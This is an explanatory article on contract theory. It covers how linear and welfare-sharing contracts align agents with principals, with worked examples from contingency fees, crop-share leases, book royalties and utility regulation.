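# Contracts that pay an agent a fixed share of the welfare it generates

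## The principal, the agent and the share

A linear contract pays the person who does a job a fixed fraction of whatever the job brings in. Sales commissions work this way, and so do farm tenancies in which tenant and landlord split the crop. Perhaps the most familiar example is the contingency fee, under which a lawyer takes a percentage of the money a client recovers, commonly a third, and nothing if the client recovers nothing. According to *Contingency Fee Conflicts* (Calandrillo, Deliganis and Brocato, 2024), it is the dominant form of payment in American personal injury cases, and lawyers often claim that it aligns their interests perfectly with their clients'. The paper rejects this claim. Contract theory, the branch of economics concerned with how one party can use payment to influence what another does, studies when a fixed fraction does align two people's interests and what goes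 wrong when it doesn't.

Suppose a case settles for $90,000. The lawyer takes $30,000 and the client keeps $60,000. If the lawyer could have earned $12,000 by spending his time on other work, he comes out only $18,000 ahead. Together they have gained $78,000, which is the settlement less the cost of the lawyer's time. The fee doesn't change that total, because it only moves money from the client to the lawyer.

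### The model

Economists call the client the principal and the lawyer the agent. The principal (she, by the field's convention) delegates the task, receives the results and pays the agent. The agent (he, or it for a firm or an AI system) chooses how to do the task.

A lawyer can read every document or skim them, and can hold out for a trial or take the first decent offer. The client sees the settlement but usually cannot tell which he did. A choice that the principal cannot observe is called a hidden action, and because of it she can pay only for results. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper to the Nobel prize that Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström shared that year, notes that the same difficulty arises if nobody can fully describe the right action in advance, or if a court could not verify afterwards which action the agent took. Economists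 call the resulting problem moral hazard, in which the agent may raise his own payoff at the expense of the total.

Results depend on luck as well as on the agent. An action therefore does not fix the result; it fixes the probability of each possible result. Three quantities describe an action:

- The reward, R, is the expected value of the results to the principal before she pays the agent, that is, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.
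- The cost, c, is what the action costs the agent in money or effort.
- Welfare, W, is the sum of all the parties' payoffs. With one principal and one agent it is R − c, because the payment cancels out.

The principal moves first by offering a contract that lists a payment for every possible result. At that point, both parties know which actions are open to the agent, what each one costs, and how likely each result is under each action. The agent accepts or refuses. If he accepts, he takes an action that the principal does not see and bears its cost. Chance then determines the result, the principal receives it, and she pays the agent the amount the contract lists for it.

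In the basic model both parties are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average payoff. The agent's best response to a contract is the action that gives him the highest expected payoff. If two actions tie, the usual assumption is that he picks the one the principal prefers, because a tiny change in the payments would make him prefer it too. Modellers also tend to give the agent one action that costs him nothing. If payments can't be negative, he then has no reason to refuse a contract, so the model doesn't need a separate condition to ensure that he accepts.

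A linear contract replaces the list of payments with a single number, the share α, which lies between 0 and 1. If the result turns out to be worth x, the agent receives αx and nothing else. On average he receives αR, and the expected payoffs are:

- Agent: αR − c
- Principal: (1 − α)R

These add up to R − c. The share divides the welfare between the parties, and it also helps determine how much welfare there is to divide, because it affects which action the agent prefers.

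"A share of welfare" is a loose description of what such a contract gives the agent. Most linear contracts pay a share of the reward and leave the agent to bear the whole cost, which affects what he chooses to do. Under a contingency fee, for example, the lawyer bears the cost of his own hours. Some fee agreements deduct expenses such as filing fees before applying the lawyer's percentage, which is slightly closer to sharing welfare, but they still don't deduct the cost of the lawyer's time.

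Many real contracts are affine, meaning that they combine a share with a fixed payment. A salesperson may earn a salary plus commission, and a franchise operator may pay a fee and keep the takings. If β is the fixed payment to the agent, the agent expects αR + β − c and the principal expects (1 − α)R − β. β is positive for the salesperson, who receives the fixed payment, and negative for the franchise operator, who pays it.

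If β can be negative, the problem has a trivial solution: the principal sells the whole project to the agent for a price just below the highest welfare he can generate, and lets him keep everything it earns. A risk-neutral agent would accept and then choose the action with the highest welfare, since all of it would be his. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, object that a salesperson does not typically buy the company from its owner. To exclude the sale, they and many others assume limited liability, which means that the agent can never receive less than a set minimum, usually zero. Other work allows payments in both directions but assumes that the agent is risk-averse, so he would want compensation for taking on all the risk. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen explain in *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (2024), a survey of the field, that either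 assumption removes the trivial solution.

Economists measure a contract against the first best, which is the highest welfare the parties could reach if the principal could observe the agent's actions and require the one she wanted. She could then make the payment depend on the action itself, so the agent would gain nothing by doing anything else.

### An example with three actions

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a small numerical example in which the agent has three actions and the result is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal.

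| Action | Cost, c | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Expected reward, R | Welfare, W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 | 4 |

Action 2 has an expected reward of 4, which is half of 1 plus half of 7. Action 3 has an expected reward of 6, which is one sixth of 1 plus five sixths of 7. Subtracting the costs gives welfare of 0, 3 and 4 for the three actions, so the first best is 4 and action 3 attains it. Moving from action 2 to action 3 raises the agent's cost by 1 and the principal's expected reward by 2, so their combined welfare rises by 1.

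The principal can only partly infer the agent's action from the result. A result of 0 means he took action 1, because no other action leads to it. A result of 1 is three times as likely under action 2 as under action 3, but action 3 still leads to it one time in six. She cannot pay only for action 3, because she never knows for certain that he took it.

A flat fee would pay the agent the same whatever he did, so he would take action 1, which costs him nothing, and welfare would be 0. Suppose the contract instead pays him 0, 1 or 3 when the result is worth 0, 1 or 7. Action 1 still earns him nothing. Action 2 pays him 2 on average and costs him 1, leaving 1. Action 3 pays him 8/3 on average and costs him 2, leaving 2/3. His best response is action 2, and the principal keeps 4 − 2 = 2. Their payoffs add up to 3, the welfare of action 2, which is 1 less than the first best.

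That contract is not linear, because it pays the agent all of a result worth 1 but only three sevenths of a result worth 7. A linear contract would pay the same share α of both, and the agent's choice of action would depend on the size of α.

### From sharecropping to hidden action

People used contracts that share results long before anyone modeled them formally. In sharecropping, a tenant farmer gives the landlord part of the harvest as rent, often half. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Adam Smith argued in the eighteenth century that this arrangement gives tenants too little incentive to improve the land. A tenant wants a large harvest, but if he invests his own savings in the soil, half of the return goes to a landlord who invested nothing.

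Lawyers' shares met more resistance. English common law had prohibited champerty since the Middle Ages. Champerty is a bargain in which an outsider pursues someone's lawsuit in return for part of the proceeds, and the courts treated contingency fees as a form of it. For much of the nineteenth century, American states disagreed about whether to allow them. The argument for access to the courts eventually won, because settlers who had been thrown off their land, and later the victims of industrial accidents, often had no other way to pay a lawyer. Calandrillo and colleagues note that the Supreme Court upheld a fee of 50% in 1884, and that Maine did not accept such fees until 1965.

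Firms face the same problem with their salespeople. A salesperson decides how hard to push each product. The company may be unable to observe that effort, but it can count the orders, so it pays a commission on them. In the 1930s, Chester Barnard took up the general question of how to get effort out of employees in large organisations.

The mathematics came later still. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) traces it to a handful of papers from around 1970. Robert Wilson in 1969 and Stephen Ross in 1973 asked when an efficient division of risk would also give the principal and the agent the same preferences among gambles. They found that it can do so when the division is linear. James Mirrlees was the first to treat the general problem of motivating an agent to work diligently. He also found it convenient to think of the agent as choosing a set of probabilities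 over results, which is how the table above describes an action.

Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, let the payment be any function of the result and asked which function is best when the agent is risk-averse. The best contract departs from an efficient division of risk by adding a bonus when the result suggests that the agent made the effort and a penalty when it suggests that the agent did not. The stronger the evidence, the larger the departure. In one of his examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine will run, on average, before it breaks down. The owner's return is proportional to the running time, x, and with the numbers Holmström chose the best payment is (x/2 + 1/4)². The repairman gets 1/16 if the machine fails at once, 1/4 if it runs for the average time of 1/2, and 25/16 if it runs for a time of 2. If the owner could observe his effort, she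 would pay him a flat 1/4. The payment curve in this example bends upwards, but Holmström remarks that it is just as easy to construct cases in which it bends downwards, is straight or has two peaks.

Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, gave a general method for finding the best contract. Earlier work had usually replaced the agent's choice with a condition from calculus, that a small change of action should not alter his payoff, but Mirrlees had shown that this shortcut can fail. Grossman and Hart instead considered each action separately. Their method finds the cheapest payments that would make the agent choose each action, then selects the action that leaves the principal with the most after she has paid. With a risk-neutral agent and limited liability, each search is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve easily.

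The contracts that come out of this procedure can be very odd. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, by Dütting and colleagues, gives an example with four actions and six possible results, worth 1, 1.1, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The best contract pays the agent nothing for the two lowest results, about 0.15 for the third, 3.93 for the fourth, 2.04 for the fifth, and nothing for the highest. A salesperson paid this way could earn more by hiding or cancelling an order in a good month.

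People very often sign contracts that pay a plain percentage, which the basic theory gives little reason to expect. The optimal payments depend on the probabilities, which differ from one job to the next, so the contracts ought to differ in shape too. Holmström concedes in his lecture that similar probabilities everywhere cannot explain the universal use of piece rates, which pay a fixed amount for each unit produced. Economists have since proposed several explanations. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, for example, Carroll (2015) proves that a linear contract is best for a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions and judges each contract by the worst that could happen under it.

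## What has to be shared for the two parties to want the same thing

A fixed percentage can be a percentage of different things. A landlord and a tenant can split the crop, or split what remains of its value after the cost of growing it. An author can take a tenth of a book's price or a tenth of the profit on it. Even when the percentages are set so that these contracts pay the agent about the same amount, they can lead him to make different choices.

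### The alignment condition

Let U_A be the agent's expected payoff, counting his pay and anything else he cares about, and let U_P be the principal's. The two of them rank all the available actions in the same order if

U_A = k × U_P + m,

where k is positive and neither k nor m depends on the action. If one action is worth $100 more to the principal than another, it is then worth k × $100 more to the agent. The constant m changes how well off the agent is, but it is the same for every action, so it has no effect on which one he prefers.

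Adding the two payoffs gives W = (1 + k) × U_P + m. Welfare rises and falls with the principal's payoff, so the action she likes best is also the first best. The agent's payoff is the fraction k/(1 + k) of welfare, plus a constant. If k is 1/3, he gets a quarter of welfare plus the constant.

An ordinary linear contract, which pays the agent a share α of output, does not make the two parties want the same thing. As Carroll notes, the principal receives (1 − α)/α times the agent's pay. But the agent cares about his pay minus his cost, and that difference is not proportional to what the principal receives.

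To see what would restore it, suppose the agent receives a fraction a of the reward and bears a fraction b of the cost, while the principal takes the rest of both:

- Agent: aR − bc
- Principal: (1 − a)R − (1 − b)c

If a equals b, the two parties' payoffs become aW and (1 − a)W, and both want the highest welfare. If a and b differ, one party gives the cost too much weight relative to the reward and the other gives it too little, so they could disagree about which of two actions is better. Four common ways of paying an agent differ only in the values of a and b and in whether the agent also pays a fee, F.

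| Basis of payment | Fraction of reward, a | Fraction of cost, b | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of welfare | α | α | αW |
| Share of reward, agent bears the cost | α | 1 | αR − c |
| Share of revenue, principal bears the cost | α | 0 | αR |
| Whole reward in return for a fixed fee, F | 1 | 1 | W − F |

Suppose the agent chooses how much effort to make, and let R′ be the extra reward from a little more effort and c′ its extra cost. Welfare is highest where R′ = c′. An agent with a share α of welfare stops where αR′ = αc′, which is the same point, even if his share is only 1%. If he bears the whole cost but gets only a share α of the reward, he stops where αR′ = c′, which is too early by an amount that depends on how fast the cost of effort climbs. If the principal bears the cost, he continues until R′ = 0, where more effort no longer raises the reward. If he bears the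 whole cost and pays the principal a fixed fee to keep the whole reward, he again stops where R′ = c′.

In the earlier example with three actions, welfare was 0, 3 and 4. If the agent receives 40 per cent of welfare, he gets 0, 1.2 or 1.6, so he chooses action 3, the first best. If he instead receives 40 per cent of the reward and bears the costs himself, he nets 0, 0.6 or 0.4, so he chooses action 2.

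### Fertilizer on a rented field

The North Central Farm Management Extension Committee's *Crop Share Rental Agreements For Your Farm* (2011), a guide for American landowners and farmers, has a worked example that covers all four cases. The crop sells for $4 a bushel and fertilizer costs 40 cents a pound. The farmer, who is the agent, decides how much to spread. These are the last five rows of the example, in dollars per acre:

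| Fertilizer (lb) | Yield (bushels) | Crop less fertilizer | Farmer gets half the crop, buys all the fertilizer | Farmer gets half the crop, buys none | Farmer gets half the crop, buys half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 168 | 624 | 288 | 336 | 312 |
| 140 | 175 | 644 | **294** | 350 | 322 |
| 160 | 178 | **648** | 292 | 356 | **324** |
| 180 | 179 | 644 | 286 | 358 | 322 |
| 200 | 180 | 640 | 280 | **360** | 320 |

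An owner who farmed the land herself would use 160 pounds of fertilizer. So would a tenant who pays a fixed cash rent, because he keeps the whole crop and buys all the fertilizer. A tenant who takes half the crop and pays for half the fertilizer also does best at 160. If he buys all of it, he stops at 140, because another 20 pounds would cost him $8 and add only $6 to the value of his half of the crop. If the landowner buys it all, the tenant uses 200 pounds, the most the example allows.

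When the tenant buys the fertilizer, the landowner gets half the crop without sharing that cost, so she wants him to use 200 pounds. When she buys it, she wants him to stop at 140. The tenant's preferences are the reverse. Neither wants the amount that would give the two of them the most together. The loss in this example is small, though, at $4 an acre for 140 pounds and $8 for 200, because yield hardly changes near the best amount.

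Under the guide, the parties need to match their shares of a cost to their shares of the crop only if the cost rises with the yield. Fertilizer is such a cost, and seed, pesticide and the pumping of irrigation water sometimes are. A tenant who pays for all the fuel will still plough and harvest, since without those operations he has no crop. A cost that stays the same whatever he chooses is part of the constant m, so the parties can assign it to either side.

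### A royalty on revenue

An author paid in royalties is an agent who gets a share of the revenue but pays none of the printing costs. Suppose each copy of a book costs 20 to print, and 100 − p copies sell at a price of p. The author gets 10% of the revenue and, unusually, also chooses the price.

Revenue is p(100 − p), which is highest at a price of 50. The book then brings in 2,500, of which the author gets 250. Profit before the royalty is (p − 20)(100 − p), which is highest at a price of 60. At 60 the revenue falls to 2,400 but the profit rises from 1,500 to 1,600, because the publisher prints 40 copies instead of 50. The publisher wants 60 and the author wants 50. (Strictly, a publisher that pays the royalty would go slightly above 60, to about 61, since the royalty adds to what each sale costs it.)

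| Price | Copies | Revenue | Profit before royalty | Author's 10% of revenue | Left for the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 250 | 1,250 |
| 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 240 | 1,360 |

If the author took a share of profit instead, he would choose a price of 60 at any percentage. He would need more than 10%, because 10% of the profit is only 160. At 16% he would receive 256 and the publisher would keep 1,344, so both would be better off than when he took 10% of the revenue and set the price at 50.

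Changing the royalty rate without changing the base does much less. *The Economics of Authors' Royalty Contracts* (Gemmell, 1989) examines the supposed conflict between authors who want the price that maximises sales and publishers who want the one that maximises profit. It finds little room for a change of rate that would make both better off. It also finds that, if the publisher sets the price, the author's receipts first rise with the royalty rate and then fall. The same happens with the numbers above. At a royalty of 80%, the publisher would have to charge 100 just to cover its printing, and nobody buys the book at that price.

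The same conflict can arise over which format to sell. The Authors Guild's *Half of Net Proceeds Is the Fair Royalty Rate for E-Books* (2015) gives figures for Laura Hillenbrand's *Unbroken*. Each hardcover sold earned the author $4.05 and the publisher $5.45, for a total of $9.50. Each e-book earned the author $3.38 and the publisher $9.62, for a total of $13.00. The e-book therefore earned more for the two combined but less for the author. The Guild is a party to this dispute, since it campaigns for higher e-book royalties, but its complaint would make no sense if the two sides' earnings rose and fell together.

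Even "revenue" can mean either the selling price or the amount the seller receives. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes a publisher that pays a 10% royalty on a selling price of $20 but receives only $10 a copy after a bookseller's discount, so the $2 royalty is 20% of what the publisher receives. An author on those terms gains from every deeply discounted sale, even when the publisher loses money on it.

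### Splitting the costs in the same proportion

Farmers have long split costs in the same proportion as the crop. According to SARE's *Adapting Crop Share Agreements*, a guide from an American farm research programme, about a quarter of cropland leases in Iowa are crop-share leases. In most of these, the landowner and the tenant each take half the yield and pay half the cost of seed, fertilizer and pesticide.

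Allen and Lueck (1993), in *Transaction Costs and the Design of Cropshare Contracts*, tested the pattern on a 1986 survey of farmers and landowners in Nebraska and South Dakota. Their model predicts that a farmer will pay either the whole cost of the inputs or the same fraction of it as he receives of the crop, and the survey data supported this. The reason is probably that sharing a cost requires the landowner to check what the farmer spent. She may decide that checking is not worth the trouble and leave him to pay the whole cost, but once she is checking, she has little reason to choose any fraction except the one that makes him want the same amount of inputs as she does.

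A lease could specify 160 pounds of fertilizer instead of sharing its cost, but the landlord may not know that 160 is the right amount. *Cost-Sharing Arrangements under Sharecropping* (1986) finds that sharing costs has a clear advantage over specifying inputs when landlord and tenant have different knowledge of the production technology. A matched split therefore suits a principal who can verify what the agent spent but cannot judge how much was worth spending.

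Cost sharing does not help with costs that the landlord cannot verify. The Iowa tenant supplies all the labour himself and gets half the crop, so he still has too little reason to work hard. The same 1986 paper shows that where labour is difficult to monitor, equal shares of cost and output are no longer the best rule for the other inputs. Suppose fertilizer makes an hour of weeding more productive. If the landlord paid more than her matched share of the fertilizer, a little of it would be wasted, but the tenant might do more weeding.

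The same fix could work for lawyers, whose hours at least appear on a bill. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (2001), in *Aligning the Interests of Lawyers and Clients*, consider a lawsuit that would bring $60,000 if it succeeded. The lawyer's time is worth $200 an hour. He has a 40% chance of winning if he works 30 hours and a 70% chance if he works 60.

| Hours | Expected award | Value of his time | Welfare | Lawyer gets 25% of the award, bears all his time | Lawyer gets 25% of the award, bears 25% of his time |
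|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $24,000 | $6,000 | $18,000 | $0 | $4,500 |
| 60 | $42,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | −$1,500 | $7,500 |

A client who understood the case and paid by the hour would ask for 60 hours. Under an ordinary 25% contingency fee, the lawyer breaks even at 30 hours and would lose $1,500 at 60, so he works 30. If he receives the same fee but bears only a quarter of the cost of his time, he gets a quarter of the welfare and works 60. He would also work 60 hours for an ordinary fee of more than a third, but any percentage is enough if he bears the same share of the cost as he receives of the recovery.

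The same reasoning applies to settlement. A lawyer on an ordinary fee who settles saves all the hours a trial would take but gives up only a fraction of whatever extra the trial might bring, so he tends to settle too readily. If his share of the costs equals his share of the award, he compares the offer with the expected award minus the full cost of the trial, as an informed client would.

Somebody has to pay for the other three quarters of the lawyer's time whether or not the case is won, and clients like contingency fees because they owe nothing if they lose. Polinsky and Rubinfeld therefore have a third party, whom they call the administrator, reimburse the lawyer for that part of his time. In return, the lawyer pays the administrator an up-front fee for the case, which competing lawyers bid up until it equals the winning bidder's expected gain.

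With these numbers, the administrator breaks even when the lawyer's fraction is two sevenths, or about 29%. The lawyer then pays roughly $8,570 for the case and is reimbursed the same amount towards the cost of his 60 hours. The client expects five sevenths of $42,000, or $30,000, the same amount she would have made if she had understood the case and hired him by the hour. Under the ordinary 25% fee, she would expect $18,000.

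The scheme depends on honest timesheets, but Polinsky and Rubinfeld do not regard this as a serious obstacle. Audits are possible, lawyers can lose their licence for fraud, and many clients already pay by the hour. A lawyer who is reimbursed for only part of each hour also gains less by inventing one. These are fair answers to the concern about false hours, but they do not address how carefully a lawyer works during each hour, since a lawyer can bill the same for skimming documents as for reading them.

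An older proposal, made by Clermont and Currivan in 1978, had no administrator. The lawyer is paid the value of his time plus a percentage of the remainder if the client recovers money, and nothing otherwise. Polinsky and Rubinfeld point out that this fully aligns the lawyer's interests with the client's only when she is certain to recover something. He bears the whole cost of his time if the case is lost, so on average his share of the cost is still larger than his share of the award.

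### Selling the project to the agent

The agent's shares of the benefit and the cost also match when both are 1, as when the principal sells the agent the whole project for a fixed fee or a landowner charges a cash rent. *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* (Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) calls welfare straightforward to maximise with a single agent for this reason. The principal does not need to measure the agent's costs, because the agent already bears them.

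After the sale, her payoff is the fee whatever he does, so she has no reason to interfere or to help. This can be a drawback in litigation, because clients are often a lawyer's main source of information, and they prepare for depositions and testify at trial. Polinsky and Rubinfeld observe that a client who had sold her case outright, which the rules on champerty forbid, would have no interest in doing any of this. Their own scheme also weakens her interest somewhat, because she gains only part of the award by winning.

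The larger difficulty is that the agent may not have the money. In the example with three actions, an agent who intends to take action 3 should be willing to pay up to 4 for the project. Five times in six the result is worth 7, which leaves him 1 ahead after the price of 4 and the cost of 2. One time in six the result is worth 1, which leaves him 5 behind. He breaks even on average, but he needs savings to cover the bad outcome. Paying afterwards would not help, because a result worth 1 does not cover a debt of 4. A cautious agent might refuse the deal even if he had the savings. Farmers face a milder form of the same problem. According to the North Central guide, one advantage of crop shares is that they tie up less of the farmer's capital than a cash rent.

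### An agent with an aim of its own

In these examples the agent wanted only to earn money and avoid effort. Many agents have a larger stake in the decision. A monopoly that supplies a town's water wants profit, whereas the town's regulator also cares about the people who buy the water.

As in the book example, a price of p sells 100 − p units, and each unit costs 20. Profit is (p − 20)(100 − p). Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay, is (100 − p)²/2. Welfare is profit plus consumer surplus. Left alone, the firm charges 60. Welfare is highest at a price of 20, because everyone who values a unit at more than it costs to make gets one.

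Suppose the regulator pays the firm a fraction s of consumer surplus on top of its profit. If the firm raises its price by a small amount, it gains that amount on each of the 100 − p units it still sells. It loses the margin of p − 20 on the sales that disappear, and its payment from the regulator shrinks in proportion to s(100 − p). At the best price these effects cancel:

(1 − s)(100 − p) = p − 20, which gives p = (120 − 100s)/(2 − s).

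| s | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus | Welfare | Payment to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 46.7 | 1,422 | 1,422 | 2,844 | 711 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,200 |

Giving the firm half of consumer surplus lowers the price only a third of the way to 20. The firm keeps all of its profit but gets only half of what consumers gain, so it still gives their gains too little weight. It weighs profit and consumer surplus equally only when s = 1.

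If the firm also keeps its profit, a share of total welfare works less well than an equal share of consumer surplus. A fraction α of welfare includes a fraction α of profit, so the firm receives 1 + α times its profit and α times consumer surplus. It behaves as if s were α/(1 + α), and charges (120 + 20α)/(2 + α). A bonus equal to the whole of welfare, α = 1, lowers the price only to 46.7, and α = 9 lowers it to 27.3. No finite bonus aligns the firm completely, because α/(1 + α) approaches 1 as α grows but never reaches it.

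Consumers also couldn't afford a large bonus if they had to fund it out of their own surplus. That surplus would run out at an α of about 0.41, when the price is still about 53.

The result changes if the firm hands over its profit and receives α of welfare instead. It then holds the same fraction of profit and consumer surplus, so it charges 20 at any positive α. With α = 1/2 it would earn 1,600, as much as it made when it charged 60, and consumers would get the other 1,600, up from 800. A share slightly above a half would leave both sides better off. However, the regulator has to observe the profit to collect it. If the firm can disguise some profit as expenses, it keeps all of that amount, and its interests diverge from the regulator's to that extent.

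### Paying the agent everyone else's gains

A regulator who cannot see the firm's costs can use s = 1. In *Decentralized method for utility regulation*, Loeb and Magat (1979) proposed letting a utility choose its own price and paying it a subsidy equal to the whole consumer surplus at that price. The firm then receives profit plus consumer surplus, which is welfare, so it has the same aim as the regulator. Cowan (1995) explains in *Topics in Price Cap Regulation* that the firm will set its price equal to the cost of producing one more unit, whatever its costs are.

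The general version is a Groves payment, named after the economist Theodore Groves, who worked it out in the early 1970s for settings with many parties. Each party receives the sum of everyone else's payoffs, plus or minus an amount he cannot affect. Together with his own payoff, this gives him total welfare plus or minus a constant. Selling the project to the agent works the same way. The agent already bears his cost, the contract gives him the principal's whole reward, and the fixed fee is the constant. *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) draws this parallel and describes the firm under Loeb and Magat's subsidy as the residual claimant, the party that keeps whatever is left over.

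The obvious objection is that the subsidy is expensive. In the example it is 3,200, so the firm gets all the welfare, and consumers get none if they fund the subsidy. Armstrong and Sappington note that this is acceptable only to a regulator who cares about total welfare and not about who gets it.

Funding the subsidy from taxes creates a further cost, because taxes discourage useful activity. Armstrong and Sappington cite an estimate that in developed countries each dollar of revenue costs taxpayers about $1.30. At that rate, raising 3,200 would waste 960, more than the 800 of welfare that the scheme adds. Sharkey (1979), in a comment on *Decentralized method for utility regulation*, called the pure subsidy "wholly unworkable in practice".

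Loeb and Magat proposed ways to recover the money, each of which amounts to choosing a better constant. One is to auction the right to be the monopoly. Identical firms would bid up to 3,200 for it, and the regulator could return the money to consumers. Sharkey thought a version with an auction or a lump-sum tax had considerable merit, provided the amount left with the firm was small. But an auction needs several capable bidders with enough cash to buy the project, and Cowan doubts it would work in industries where a newcomer must sink large sums into pipes or cables, although he notes that franchises seem to work in French municipal water supply.

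The regulator can also reduce the subsidy by setting a price ceiling and paying the firm only for the consumer surplus it adds by charging less than the ceiling. With a ceiling of 60, the subsidy falls from 3,200 to 2,400, and the firm still charges 20. A lower ceiling saves more, but at a ceiling of 10 the firm would lose money at every price it could charge and would shut down. The regulator therefore still needs some idea of the firm's costs.

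Sappington and Sibley's 1988 scheme, which Cowan also describes, avoids much of this by using the previous year's welfare as the constant. Each year the firm keeps its profit and receives the increase in consumer surplus since the year before, minus the previous year's profit. Its income is therefore the change in welfare, W_t − W_(t−1). If it starts at a price of 60 and immediately drops to 20, it earns 800 in the first year and nothing more after that.

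It has no reason to delay, because it would only get the 800 later. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of a dollar next year. The firm's income over all future years is then worth

(1 − δ) × (W₁ + δW₂ + δ²W₃ + …) − W₀,

which is a positive multiple of welfare plus a constant, as the alignment condition requires. The regulator has to observe last year's total cost, but does not need to know how cost depends on output. The scheme has its own weak points. If costs rise for reasons outside the firm's control, welfare falls and the firm takes a loss. And if it knows in advance that the scheme is coming, it gains by raising its price beforehand, so that W₀ is low.

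All of these subsidies require the regulator to know the demand curve, because consumer surplus doesn't appear in a firm's accounts. If the regulator gets the curve wrong, the firm will maximise the wrong total. Cowan points to later work in which the firm reveals demand by offering customers a choice of tariffs that combine a fixed charge with a price per unit. This works if all customers are alike, or if the firm can charge each customer the most they would pay.

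## How the agent responds to a share, and which share the principal picks

When the agent bears the whole cost, like the tenant who bought all the fertilizer, a larger share of the reward brings his choice closer to the one that maximises welfare. But the principal pays the agent's share, and she chooses the share that leaves her with the most. The standard analysis assumes that the agent is risk-neutral and faces the same set of possible actions whatever the share.

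### A larger share never lowers the reward

A salesperson on a 20% commission may work quite differently from one on 10%, but his expected sales can't be lower. The proof takes a few lines. Let action i be the agent's best response to a share α, and let action j be his best response to a larger share β. Then

αR_i − c_i ≥ αR_j − c_j, because he prefers i at α, and

βR_j − c_j ≥ βR_i − c_i, because he prefers j at β.

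Add the two inequalities and the costs cancel, which leaves

(β − α)(R_j − R_i) ≥ 0.

Since β is larger than α, R_j must be at least as large as R_i.

The same inequalities limit the extra cost. The first rearranges to c_j − c_i ≥ α(R_j − R_i) and the second to c_j − c_i ≤ β(R_j − R_i). When a raise from α to β changes what the agent does, each extra dollar of reward therefore costs him between α and β dollars. If β is at most 1, the extra cost is no more than the extra reward, so welfare does not fall. If β is above 1, welfare can fall, because an agent who receives $1.20 for every dollar of reward would spend $1.10 to produce one.

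The proof works for any set of actions, finite or infinite, even if the results depend heavily on luck or effort does not have diminishing returns. It assumes that the agent cares only about his average pay and his cost.

### One line for each action

In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues drew the agent's problem as a graph that later papers have also used. It plots the agent's expected payoff against his share α, which runs from 0 to 1. An action with expected reward R and cost c appears as the straight line αR − c. The line rises with slope R from −c at α = 0, where the agent bears the cost and receives nothing, to R − c at α = 1, where he keeps the whole reward.

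At any given share, the agent picks the action whose line is highest. The path along the top of all the lines is their upper envelope. From left to right, one line can overtake another only if it is steeper, so the reward rises at every switch, as the proof requires. *The Complexity of Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2020) points out that the last action on the envelope has the highest welfare, because the height of a line at the right-hand edge is the welfare of that action.

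Two lines cross where αR_i − c_i = αR_j − c_j, which gives the share at which the agent switches from i to j:

α = (c_j − c_i)/(R_j − R_i).

This is the extra cost divided by the extra reward. He switches once his share of the additional reward covers the additional cost.

Some actions have lines that never reach the top, so the agent never chooses them under any linear contract. In the earlier example, action 2 has a reward of 4 and a cost of 1, and action 3 has a reward of 6 and a cost of 2. Suppose the agent also had an action with a reward of 5 and a cost of 1.6. Its welfare would be 3.4, higher than action 2's welfare of 3, but he would not choose it at any share because its cost exceeds 1.5, the average cost of actions 2 and 3. It comes closest at a share of one half, where it would earn him 0.9, while actions 2 and 3 would each earn him 1.

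### The example with three actions

Without that additional action, the agent chooses among actions with payoffs of 0, 4α − 1 and 6α − 2. The principal receives (1 − α)R from whichever action the agent takes.

| Share, α | Agent's payoff from action 1 | From action 2 | From action 3 | His choice | Principal's payoff | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.6 | −1.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
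| 0.40 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 2 | 2.04 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The agent switches from action 1 to action 2 at a share of (1 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 0.25, and from action 2 to action 3 at (2 − 1)/(6 − 4) = 0.5. At each of these shares he is indifferent between the two actions, so he takes the one the principal prefers.

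Between switches the agent's action does not change, so raising the share only transfers money from the principal to him. Her payoff falls steadily until he switches, jumps, and then falls again, so her best share must be one of the switching points. In this example, the switching points 0.25 and 0.5 both give her 3. At 0.25 welfare is 3 and she receives all of it. At 0.5 welfare is 4, the first best, but the agent receives the additional 1.

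Switching at 0.5 leaves the agent no better off, so the principal receives the whole increase in welfare and her payoff jumps from 2 to 3. This gain only offsets what she lost by raising the share from 0.25 to 0.5. She gave up a quarter of the reward of 4 that she would have had anyway, which is 1, and she gets half of the additional reward of 2, which is also 1.

Small changes to the numbers break the tie. If action 3 cost 1.9, the second switch would come at a share of 0.45, and the principal would choose that share and keep 3.3. If it cost 2.1, the switch would come at 0.55, where she would keep only 2.7. She would instead offer a quarter, and the agent would take action 2, even though action 3 would still have the highest welfare, at 3.9.

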